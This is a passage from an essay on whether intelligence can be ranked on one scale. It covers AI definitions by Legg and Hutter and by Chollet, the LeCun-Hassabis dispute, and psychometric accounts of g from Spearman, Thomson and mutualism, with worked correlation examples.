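Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject the idea of ranking all minds on one line, imagine how someone might try to build such a scale. The person would list the types of mental task, give each a weight, score a system on all of them, and combine the results, perhaps with a rule that serious incompetence at an important task lowers the total. They think any way of taking these steps would be arbitrary. Even if every item on the list counts equally, the score depends on how the tasks are divided. Language makes up half the score if the list is "games" and "language", but only a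 quarter if games are split into chess, go and poker.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also don't think we can avoid this problem by looking for weights that don't favour human interests. Legg and Hutter's formula is probably the best-known attempt. It favours no culture or species, but its weights still depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. Leike and Hutter's theorems therefore support Chilson and Schwitzgebel on this point, at least until someone finds a good reason to prefer one machine.

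Some pairs of agents can still be ranked. An agent C with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.85 in the earlier example would rank above both A and B whatever the weights. This gives a partial order, which Yudkowsky had also been willing to settle for, with no ranking for pairs like A and B.

Leike and Hutter proved that a partial order of agents across all computable environments never ranks one agent above another. If two agents act differently at some point, there is an environment that from then on gives full reward to the weaker agent and none to the other. To get any ranking, we have to restrict the list of environments, for instance to tasks that people do for a living. That restriction is also a choice, but it is less demanding than fixing exact weights, because we only have to say which environments count and not how much each one counts.

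A long list of environments also leaves few pairs of agents ranked if abilities are unrelated. Suppose that each of two agents is equally likely to be ahead in any environment, independently of the others. The chance that one or the other leads in every environment is 1 in 4 with three environments and 1 in 512 with ten. Far more pairs can be ranked if agents that do well in one environment tend to do well in others. The usefulness of the partial order therefore depends on how abilities are correlated in actual minds, which we can't settle by definition.

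We can often rank two agents even when neither wins in every environment. In the example, A beats B only if the first environment has more than 60% of the total weight. People who disagree about the exact weights will all rank B first if they agree that no single environment should count for that much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument works well against close comparisons between agents with very different strengths, but it is much weaker when one agent is ahead under every weighting that anyone would seriously defend.

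### How quickly an agent learns

A definition with an arbitrary element can still be useful. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. Carnap judged a replacement by its similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, and thought we should not ask whether it was correct. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it was more fruitful, without having to prove the old usage false. Chen applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions of intelligence, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, and then proposes a seventh, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

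François Chollet, a French AI researcher, proposed the definition based on learning efficiency in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or by building the answers in. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

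According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's summary, he complains that AI research fails to distinguish success at particular tasks from adaptability to different ones. They compare this to psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems). Their own definition includes both, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weigh them against each other.

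Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational efficiency out of their measure. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that machines built with it were intelligent because they used so much computation. They did point out that their measure rewards learning quickly from data, since a slow learner misses rewards along the way. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted to divide bits of optimisation by the resources used.

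The larger disagreement with Chollet is therefore over built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter said they would not care if a high-scoring agent was just a gigantic table of ready-made answers. Leike and Hutter later proved that such a table can get as close as you like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's moves for enough steps, as long as rewards in the distant future count for little. For Chollet, the table has not acquired any skills, because all of them were built in.

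Which definition is better depends on what we want to know. An agent with a dangerous skill is dangerous regardless of how quickly it learned the skill or how much its training cost. But developers can't prepare an agent for everything, and how quickly it learns is a better guide to what it will do in a situation nobody foresaw. Chollet's definition still has the problem of weights, because someone has to choose the new tasks and decide how much built-in knowledge is equivalent to an hour of practice.

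### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025 two prominent figures in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the concept in *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the term refers to human-level intelligence, that humans are highly specialised, and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which people play badly by the standards of machines because we can't hold enough lines of play in memory.

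LeCun also offered a reason the illusion is so convincing. In a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he observed that we can think only of problems we are able to imagine. If whole classes of problem are beyond our imagination, we will never notice that we can't solve them.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wasn't referring to Legg and Hutter's score, although Legg co-founded DeepMind with him. In The Decoder's account, Hassabis accepted that no free lunch matters in practice, since any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that a general architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough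 time, memory and data. He described both human brains and today's large AI models as approximations of Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program.

LeCun and Hassabis were partly talking about different things. LeCun's claim is about how well people actually do across all possible problems, and he is surely right that we cover only a small part of that range. Hassabis's claim is about what a system could do without practical limits, but that standard is too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. We want to know how much a system can learn with the time and memory it has.

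Hassabis gave better evidence when he said it was amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. LeCun's example shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but an agent can be general without being the best at anything. Someone who can learn to play chess, keep accounts and sail a boat, all passably, has a wide range of abilities even if a machine beats her at every game.

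## How Spearman's g is calculated and what it shows

Whether people who learn chess easily also tend to keep good accounts is a question for data. Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, was one of the first to collect suitable data, and psychologists still use a modified form of his analysis. For *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (Spearman 1904), he obtained examination results in four subjects from a boys' preparatory school, along with a ranking of the boys' musical ability. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. These were the correlations:

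| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with rank in classics than with pitch discrimination. The figures for pitch and music come from only 22 boys, and in a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.7.

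Later researchers found the same pattern so often that it has a name, the positive manifold. *If you are good at one intelligence task* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) used 62 tasks, and each participant did about seven of them. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of tasks, 98% correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.41. Even the task least related to the others had an average correlation of 0.18 with them. The positive manifold is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. *g versus c*, which compares the intelligence of individuals and groups, points out that archives of older test results contain many correlations that are low, zero or negative.

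### The one-factor model

Spearman supposed that each score has two parts. One comes from a factor common to all the tests, *g*, and the other is specific to the test and includes luck on the day. Statisticians rescale the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they give *g* the same scale. For the first test, the model is then

score₁ = λ₁g + e₁

Here λ₁ (lambda) is the test's loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and e₁ is the specific part. The model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, so *g* is the only reason the tests correlate.

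On this scale, the correlation between two tests is the average product of their scores. Multiplying λ₁g + e₁ by λ₂g + e₂ gives four terms. Three of them contain a specific part multiplied by something unrelated to it, so they average zero. The fourth is λ₁λ₂g², which averages λ₁λ₂ because *g* has a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is therefore the product of their loadings. The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Factor Analysis* (2010) extend this derivation to any number of factors.

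Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.8 (vocabulary), 0.7 (arithmetic), 0.6 (puzzles) and 0.5 (memory). Their six correlations must be:

| | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Puzzles | | | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs. For each, we can multiply the correlations of the two pairs:

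- vocabulary with arithmetic, and puzzles with memory: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- vocabulary with puzzles, and arithmetic with memory: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary with memory, and arithmetic with puzzles: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products agree because each contains all four loadings once. Most sets of six correlations don't have this property, so researchers can use it to check whether one factor is enough. In Spearman's table, the same three products for classics, French, English and maths are fairly close, at 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

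Researchers have to work out the loadings from the correlations. If we multiply vocabulary's correlation with arithmetic (0.56) by its correlation with puzzles (0.48), then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles (0.42), the loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel. The result is 0.64, and its square root, 0.8, is vocabulary's loading. Real correlations don't fit perfectly, so a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce them all.

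The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that *g* accounts for. In the example, the shares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, so *g* accounts for an average of 43.5% of the variance in the four tests. The rest is specific to each test.

Published percentages aren't always comparable with this one because many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, without first setting aside the specific parts. It gives 57% for the same six correlations, and it gave 45% for the tasks that Erceg and colleagues used.

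Nobody can calculate a person's *g* exactly from the scores either. Someone who does well on all four tests may have a high *g*, or may have done well on the part specific to each test. With the loadings above, the best weighted sum of the scores correlates at about 0.89 with *g*.

### Thurstone's separate abilities and Carroll's hierarchy

The one-factor model failed when psychologists applied it to larger and more varied sets of tests. Suppose the puzzles and the memory test both use pictures, which raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.45. The first of the three products rises to 0.252 while the others stay at 0.168, and no single factor can produce that pattern. Spearman had already found a mild case of this. He calculated that what two Latin papers had in common overlapped by only 74% with what two French papers had in common, so each pair also shared something specific to its language.

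In the 1930s Louis Leon Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, replaced the single factor with seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial ability, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. On this view a person has a profile of abilities, and an overall score is just an average of them.

Correlations alone can't decide between Thurstone's approach and Spearman's. Imagine two verbal and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind have a correlation of 0.52, and tests of different kinds have a correlation of 0.20. Here are two sets of loadings, each with two uncorrelated factors:

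| | General factor | Verbal-versus-spatial factor | Mainly verbal factor | Mainly spatial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tests | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Spatial tests | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

With two factors, we predict the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. The first two columns give 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for tests of the same kind and 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 for tests of different kinds. The last two columns give 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 and 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Both descriptions fit the correlations perfectly, but only one of them has a general factor. Statisticians call this the rotation problem, and collecting more scores on the same tests doesn't solve it.

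Most psychologists now use a hierarchy that includes both ideas. Thurstone's abilities also correlate with one another, so one can calculate a higher factor from them. The American psychologist John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of studies in 1993 and arranged the results in three layers. Gottfredson's *g Theory* describes these as narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones in the middle, and *g* at the top. The broad abilities are reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, memory, retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and two kinds of speed.

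In a simple hierarchy of this kind, a test's loading on *g* is the product of the loadings between the test and *g*. If a spelling test has a loading of 0.9 on verbal ability, and verbal ability has a loading of 0.8 on *g*, then the spelling test has a loading of 0.72 on *g*.

### g and causal g

The *g* described so far is a statistic. Causal *g* is the further claim that one real property of the mind or brain produces the statistical factor, so that people with more of this property do better on all the tests. Spearman thought of the property as a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed or working memory. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, most researchers agree that a general factor can describe the positive manifold, but its meaning is still in dispute.

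The two claims are easy to confuse because the equation for a test score makes *g* look like one of the things that produce the score. Spearman was more careful than many of his successors. He attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which allowed for more than one function.

The common cause might not be mental. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Suppose that verbal skill, spatial skill and problem-solving depend on separate parts of the brain and separate genes, and that training one does nothing for the others. Good food, health and schooling in childhood would still tend to improve all three, so their scores would correlate, and the general factor would reflect the quality of people's childhoods.

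### Why positive correlations guarantee a dominant factor

Shalizi's main argument is that the prominence of *g* in test results is no evidence for causal *g*, because it follows from the positive correlations by algebra:

1. Put the correlations between the tests in a square table, and suppose that all of them are positive.
2. Look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance.
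3. All of its weights will be positive. A negative weight would make some tests partly cancel others, and changing it to a positive one would make the sum vary more.
4. So there is always one leading factor, and every test correlates positively with it, whatever produced the correlations.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem is the exact version of step 3, and it also guarantees that no other factor explains as much variance as the first. This part of the argument isn't controversial. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?*, an article on general and specific abilities at work, also notes that the positive manifold guarantees positive correlations with the leading component.

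The theorem doesn't determine how large the leading factor will be, so Shalizi ran simulations. He generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and on average a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance. When he capped the correlations at one half, it still accounted for 29%. He put the usual figure for real intelligence tests at around a third.

He found the same thing when he analysed ten attributes of different car models. The leading factor was roughly size. Price, weight, length and horsepower rose with it, and fuel economy fell. We don't need to suppose that a hidden essence of bigness causes the rest. Human traits other than intelligence have leading factors too. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites leading factors that account for 40% to 50% of the variance in measures of personality,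 compared with 41% to 64% in measures of cognitive ability.

Across the 62 tasks that Erceg and colleagues used, the leading component accounted for 45% of the variance. It would have accounted for 42% if every pair of tasks had correlated at exactly the average of 0.41, so the percentage adds little information beyond the average correlation.

A leading factor is guaranteed, but a good fit to the one-factor model isn't. In Shalizi's first random example, the loadings implied a correlation of 0.52 between two tests whose actual correlation was 0.24. A defender of *g* could point to this difference, but large sets of real tests don't fit the one-factor model either. Even a perfect fit wouldn't establish that *g* causes test performance, since Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a great many independent abilities can produce the same pattern of correlations as a single factor.

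The algebra does not explain why the correlations are positive. People who are good with words could have been bad at puzzles, for instance because time spent on one leaves less for the other. The table would then have contained negative correlations, and the theorem would not have applied. The positive manifold is therefore an empirical finding about people, unless test makers produced it.

Shalizi thinks the positive correlations between intelligence tests are largely a product of how psychologists choose the tests. He argues that they accept a new test only if it correlates well with established ones, then cite the correlations as evidence for *g*. His argument has some merit. *g versus c* suggests that negative correlations may be a reason to drop the "rotten apples", the parts of a test that correlate negatively with the others, from its next version. The remaining parts would then show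 a more consistent pattern of positive correlations than researchers started with.

### Whether test makers built the correlations in

Selection by test makers doesn't seem to explain the correlations, because they aren't much weaker among tasks that nobody chose for being correlated. Spearman found them in school marks, and nobody designed lessons in classics and maths to agree with an IQ test. On a larger scale, Kaufman et al. (2012) calculated one general factor from ability tests and another from tests of school achievement. The two factors had an average correlation of 0.83, and the correlation generally rose with age, from 0.77 to 0.94.

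Video games are less like schoolwork, and their makers don't care whether scores correlate with IQ. Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015), in *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)*, found a correlation of 0.93 between a general factor from commercial games and one from intelligence tests. The correlation might have been so high because the games resembled mental tests. So Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligence and video games*, tested 134 people on ten games of various genres, including Space Invaders and Splatoon. The correlation was lower but still high, at 0.79.

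Another approach is to compare the *g* from different sets of tests. Shalizi claimed that different sets would give different general factors, which would agree only by luck. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues had already published evidence against this in *Just one g* (2004). They analysed the results of 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and the twins' spouses, on 42 tests from three collections, or batteries, by different makers. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and the ability to picture patterns. The third was the Wechsler scale, a widely used IQ test that mostly asks people to produce answers rather than choose from a list.

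Johnson and colleagues grouped the tests in each of three batteries into broad abilities, then calculated a separate *g* from each battery's abilities. The correlations between the three versions of *g* were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Raven's matrices, a puzzle test many people regard as the purest measure of *g*, had a loading of 0.67, lower than all three vocabulary tests, which had loadings above 0.8. A test about relationships in a family tree had the highest loading, at 0.85.

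A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The *g* factors from different batteries correlated at 0.95 or higher, except with the one from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar kinds of puzzle. Its correlations were as low as 0.77, so Shalizi's warning does apply to narrow batteries. RIOT IQ (2025), a company that offers its own intelligence test, also cites a 2001 study in which *g* from a standard battery correlated at 0.98 with *g* from a battery that was not designed to measure it.

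A correlation of 0.99 between two versions of *g* is an estimate of what the correlation between people's scores would be without luck and the parts specific to each test. Spearman used a simple form of this calculation in 1904, dividing the average correlation between tests in different groups by the average correlation between tests in the same group. If the two groups have different averages, the divisor is the square root of their product. When tests have a correlation of 0.4 both within and between groups, the result is 1. Leaving aside the grouping into broad abilities, a result near 1 therefore means that a test correlates about as strongly with another maker's tests as with the others in its own battery.

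That is hard to explain if each maker just collected tests that happened to agree with one another. But all the makers had similar ideas about what belongs in a mental test, and so did Johnson and colleagues, who left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they did not consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability.

The result also fits several explanations of *g*. The general factors of varied batteries will agree if every battery draws on the same single ability, or if each draws broadly on the same large stock of separate abilities. Johnson and colleagues said that their findings provide no evidence about the biological basis of *g*. They estimated that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and warned against treating the rest as noise, because different tests can measure much of it reliably.

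### Why g does not measure cross-domain ability

Suppose psychologists added a test in which people hear a short story and retell it in their own words, and every adult got full marks. No chimpanzee could do this, but the test would contribute nothing to *g*, because adults' scores would have zero variance and so no correlation with anything.

Giving all five pupils in the earlier table fifty extra marks would not have changed the correlation. Likewise, *g* does not depend on the population's average, so it leaves out nearly everything that people can do and other animals can't.

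IQ scores also show only how people compare with each other. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so an IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people of the same age. If everyone became twice as good at every task, the average IQ on a newly standardised test would still be 100. Gottfredson, a strong defender of *g*, defines it as variation within a population and points out that IQ scores don't describe what people at each level can do.

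Even within one species, *g* depends on whom we test. In one of Shalizi's simulations, two tests had a correlation of 0.24. The correlation fell to 0.02 when he kept only the simulated people who scored above 120 on the first test, although nobody's abilities had changed.

Yudkowsky, whose measure of optimisation power was meant to apply to any mind, compares the use of *g* in AI to a mistaken way of studying flight. Someone who wants to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air. Testing many pigeons for a general factor that predicts which ones fly faster or turn more tightly would be much less useful. Wings might contribute little to such a factor, because every healthy pigeon has them.

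Yudkowsky counts *g* as some evidence for general intelligence, because he thinks there would probably be no IQ without general intelligence. But he finds the difference between humans and chimpanzees much more persuasive. Humans are better at a huge range of tasks that evolution never prepared them for, such as proving theorems and landing probes on Mars, which suggests that these tasks have some mental work in common.

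That comparison has its own weakness, because a gap between two species can have many causes. In *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?* (Aris 2022), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that new adaptations in humans made cumulative culture possible, and that culture then brought the extra power. Chimpanzees do not inherit a comparable body of knowledge built up over thousands of years.

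In the same discussion, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that psychologists use "intelligence" to mean either the mental abilities that all humans share or the differences in ability between individuals. *g* belongs to the second meaning, and Miller thought it a serious misunderstanding to treat it as a distinctive faculty of the human mind. Specialists in individual differences often use the word in the second sense without comment. For example, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* introduces "intelligence" as one of several terms for human differences in thinking skills. Miller complained that people who write about AI mix the two meanings, for instance when they imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900.

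On the usual scale, an IQ of 900 would be more than 53 standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in a billion scores 190 or higher, which is six standard deviations above average. IQ only ranks people against each other, so scores beyond that are meaningless because there is nobody to compare with.

Bostrom's account of superintelligence relies on a rising level of general ability, but he did not think IQ could measure that ability. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a passage from his 2014 book in which he considers a future AI with an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom wrote that we would have no idea what such an AI could do. It might have less general intelligence than an ordinary adult, because it could be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve typical test questions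 extremely well and do little else. He expected the same difficulty with newer measures intended for any information-processing system, since we still could not infer from a superhuman score what the system could achieve in the world.

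## How g can arise from many separate abilities

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, produced a general factor with dice. He started from an existing demonstration in which someone throws twenty dice and records the total, then rethrows ten of them and records the new total of all twenty. Over many repetitions, the two totals have a correlation of one half, because half the dice are unchanged. If the two throws use different numbers of dice, the correlation is the number of unchanged dice divided by the square root of the product of those two numbers.

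Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, set up ten imaginary tests and 145 dice. Of the dice, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five. Two of the tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common, so their correlation should be 5 ÷ √(20 × 21), or 0.24. One throw of all 145 dice gave one imaginary boy his marks on the ten tests. Thomson and his students did this for a class of 36 imaginary boys, which took 5,220 dice throws.

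Thomson then applied Spearman's check for a general factor. If a single factor produces all the correlations, each column of the correlation table is a multiple of every other column, so any two columns should correlate at 1. The marks generated by dice gave an average of 1.04 (a correction for chance error can push the figure above 1), and a stricter version of the check gave 1.01. Anyone who didn't know where the marks came from would have concluded that a general factor produced them. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 boys even to begin to distinguish his table from one produced by a general factor.

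Spearman replied by comparing Thomson's arrangement of dice to prearranged cards and coins. Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but said this didn't matter because Spearman's check had failed to detect it. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. The mathematics left that question open.

### Drawing elements at random

Thomson later dropped the hand-picked arrangement. In his sampling theory, the mind contains many independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random subset of them. A bond could be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a small habit of thought.

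Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 400 of them. Two tests will share about 40% of their elements, or 160. The correlation between them is then 160 ÷ √(400 × 400) = 0.40. People who are strong in the elements that one test uses tend to do better on the other, even though no general ability is present.

The tests need not draw the same number of elements. In the earlier example, vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory had loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on *g*. Suppose instead that there is no *g* and the tests draw 640, 490, 360 and 250 of the 1,000 elements. On average, all six correlations are the same as before. Vocabulary and arithmetic, for instance, share about 314 elements, and 314 ÷ √(640 × 490) is 0.56. A test's apparent loading is the square root of the share of the pool that it uses.

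Shalizi simulated a larger version in *g, a Statistical Myth*. He used a pool of 500 abilities and 11 tests, the number in an older Wechsler battery. Each test drew on a random number of abilities from the pool and some that no other test used. In total there were 2,766 abilities, all independent and about equally important. When 1,000 simulated people took the tests, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96, and a standard statistical check gave no reason to add a second factor. Only three abilities counted towards all 11 tests, too few to explain the result because every test used at least 232.

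That first run was high by chance. Over 1,000 repeats, each with a new random draw, the average was 29%, close to Shalizi's figure of around a third for real tests. Shalizi didn't offer the model as a serious account of thinking. He thought its main fault was that it reproduces *g* too well, because real test batteries fail the check for a single factor.

Heritability, which defenders of *g* also cite, doesn't show that *g* is a single ability. A trait is heritable if some of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences, and if separate abilities are heritable, any sum of them will be too. Shalizi gives the example of adding someone's height to the level of fat in their blood, which would produce a heritable but meaningless total.

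### Objections to sampling

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two well-known defenders of *g*, rejected Thomson's theory. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise their objections before proposing a theory of their own:

- Complex tests should have high loadings, because they use many elements, but some very narrow tests have high loadings too.
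- Similar tests should correlate strongly. Yet repeating a list of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating one backwards, while some tasks that seem unrelated correlate highly.
- Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas the theory predicts general impairment.

A defender of sampling can answer all of these objections. Suppose that repeating digits forwards uses 100 elements, and repeating them backwards uses the same 100 plus 300 more for reversing the list. The correlation is 100 ÷ √(100 × 400) = 0.5, even though the backwards test uses every element of the forwards test. A test that looks narrow may still draw on many elements. Some elements may also be used in far more tests than others, as in process overlap theory, a more recent theory related to Thomson's. And if related elements sit close together in the brain, an injury can remove one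 cluster and miss the others. Specific damage is also awkward for causal *g*. Shalizi notes that studies of brain injuries have revealed many specific links between abilities, none of which factor analysis had predicted.

These answers make the theory very hard to refute. Nobody has a way to count the elements in a test, except by working backwards from the correlations that the elements are supposed to explain. According to Tredoux (2025), Jensen also complained that the theory was too vague to be directly falsifiable, and this seems a better objection than the other three. (Van der Maas and colleagues think Jensen was inconsistent, because he used similar arguments himself when discussing whether *g* is a single process.)

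Spearman made a different objection, that sampling leaves no room for individual differences. For example, suppose a test uses 400 elements and everyone has a 50% chance of possessing each one. The average person has 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of people have between 190 and 210. Correlations don't show how similar people are, because they don't depend on the size of the differences. Thomson replied that people might also differ in the quality of their bonds. But if some people's bonds are better across the board, the bonds are no longer independent, and the explanation again relies on something general. Thomson could have replied instead that ten extra elements make a big difference on a hard test.

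In his reassessment of the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, Tredoux mostly sides with Spearman. In Thomson's theory any bond can help with any test, so Tredoux regards each bond as a small piece of general ability, and the whole pool as "a gaggle of little gs". He argues that Thomson simply assumed that tests draw on different shares of the pool, which amounts to assuming their g loadings. He also asks how the bonds would work together. Many problems have steps that depend on earlier ones, and adding more bonds won't solve them unless something organises the work.

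Tredoux is right about the algebra, as the four tests show. But if the two models give the same correlations, those correlations support Spearman no more than Thomson. Tredoux's description also obscures that improving one of Thomson's bonds helps only the tests that use it, while improving Spearman's single common cause would help with everything.

Thomson's own position changed over time. In an obituary of Spearman he wrote that there probably is a general factor. In the 1950 edition of his book he suggested that the dispute would disappear if people treated factors as statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than a cost-of-living index. The next edition, a year later, left out this suggestion.

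### Whether a sum of separate abilities is real

A sum of independent parts is still a real quantity. The rocks in a pile may have unrelated weights, but a lorry driver still needs to know their total weight. In the same way, a person's total across all 1,000 of Thomson's elements is a fact about that person.

The total also behaves statistically like *g*. It correlates with a 400-element test at 400 ÷ √(400 × 1,000) = 0.63, the loading that the one-factor model would give. Among people with the same total, scores on two such tests would on average be uncorrelated. "Myth" is therefore too strong a word if it means that no such quantity exists. Shalizi is arguing against *g* as a cause, and he accepts that IQ has some ability to predict things like college grades.

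Still, the total weight of the pile doesn't cause any rock to be heavy, and nobody can make every rock heavier by adjusting the total. Two people with equal totals may also have quite different elements. The comparison works because only the total weight affects a lorry, but a task that depends on forty particular elements is more like a wall that needs rocks of certain shapes. The total is a good guide to cross-domain ability only if most tasks draw widely and fairly evenly on the pool of elements.

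### Skills that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other develop. They called this mutualism and borrowed its mathematics from ecology. Suppose biologists compare several lakes and find that those with cleaner water also have more kinds of plants and fish. This could happen because the species support one another, without any hidden quality that makes some lakes better. Children's skills may support one another in the same way. A better short-term memory helps a child develop good strategies, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

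The model has one growth equation for each skill:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is how fast skill x grows. On the right, a sets the pace, and K is the limit the skill would reach on its own, perhaps set by the size or speed of the brain systems behind it. The first term describes growth that starts fast and levels off at K. The second term adds the help from every other skill, and M is the strength of that help, or coupling. In the basic model, a and K vary between people, while M is the same for everyone.

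With two skills and a coupling of 0.2 in both directions, growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x₁ = (K₁ + 0.2K₂) ÷ 0.96, and x₂ has the same form with the limits swapped. A child whose limits are both 3 reaches 3.75 in each skill. If the first limit is 4 instead, the skills reach 4.79 and 3.96, so the second skill is higher even though its own limit is still 3.

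Suppose the two limits vary independently between people, each with a variance of 1. We can ignore the 0.96, because rescaling both skills equally doesn't change their correlation. Each skill has a variance of 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. Their covariance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, because each limit affects one skill at full strength and the other at a fifth of that. The correlation is therefore 0.4 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.38.

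Much weaker couplings are enough when there are more skills. Two skills with a coupling of 0.05 correlate at only 0.10, but when Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 16 skills with that coupling in 1,000 people, the correlations were around 0.5 and one factor fitted them well. The correlations still tended to be positive when about a fifth of the couplings were negative, as they might be if practising one skill takes time from another. When couplings were stronger within four groups of skills than between them, the result was four group factors with *g* above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy. But if two skills have a coupling of 1 or more, each gain in one brings at least an equal gain in the other, and growth never stops.

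In this model, one person may score well on everything because their memory has an exceptionally high limit, and another because their language ability does, so no single property of the brain has to match *g*. According to the paper, the best way to refute the model would be to find a variable that correlated perfectly with *g*. Researchers have tested reaction time, the speed of nerve signals and the brain's use of glucose, and found correlations but no single cause.

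The model also predicts that a child's early scores are poor predictors of later ones, because the starting levels do not appear in the final equations. This fits a 1949 study that found essentially no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and at 18. The support is fairly weak, though, because tests for babies may measure different things from later tests.

### Following people over time

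More specifically, mutualism predicts that people with larger vocabularies will improve more at reasoning than others who start out reasoning equally well, and that good reasoners will gain more vocabulary.

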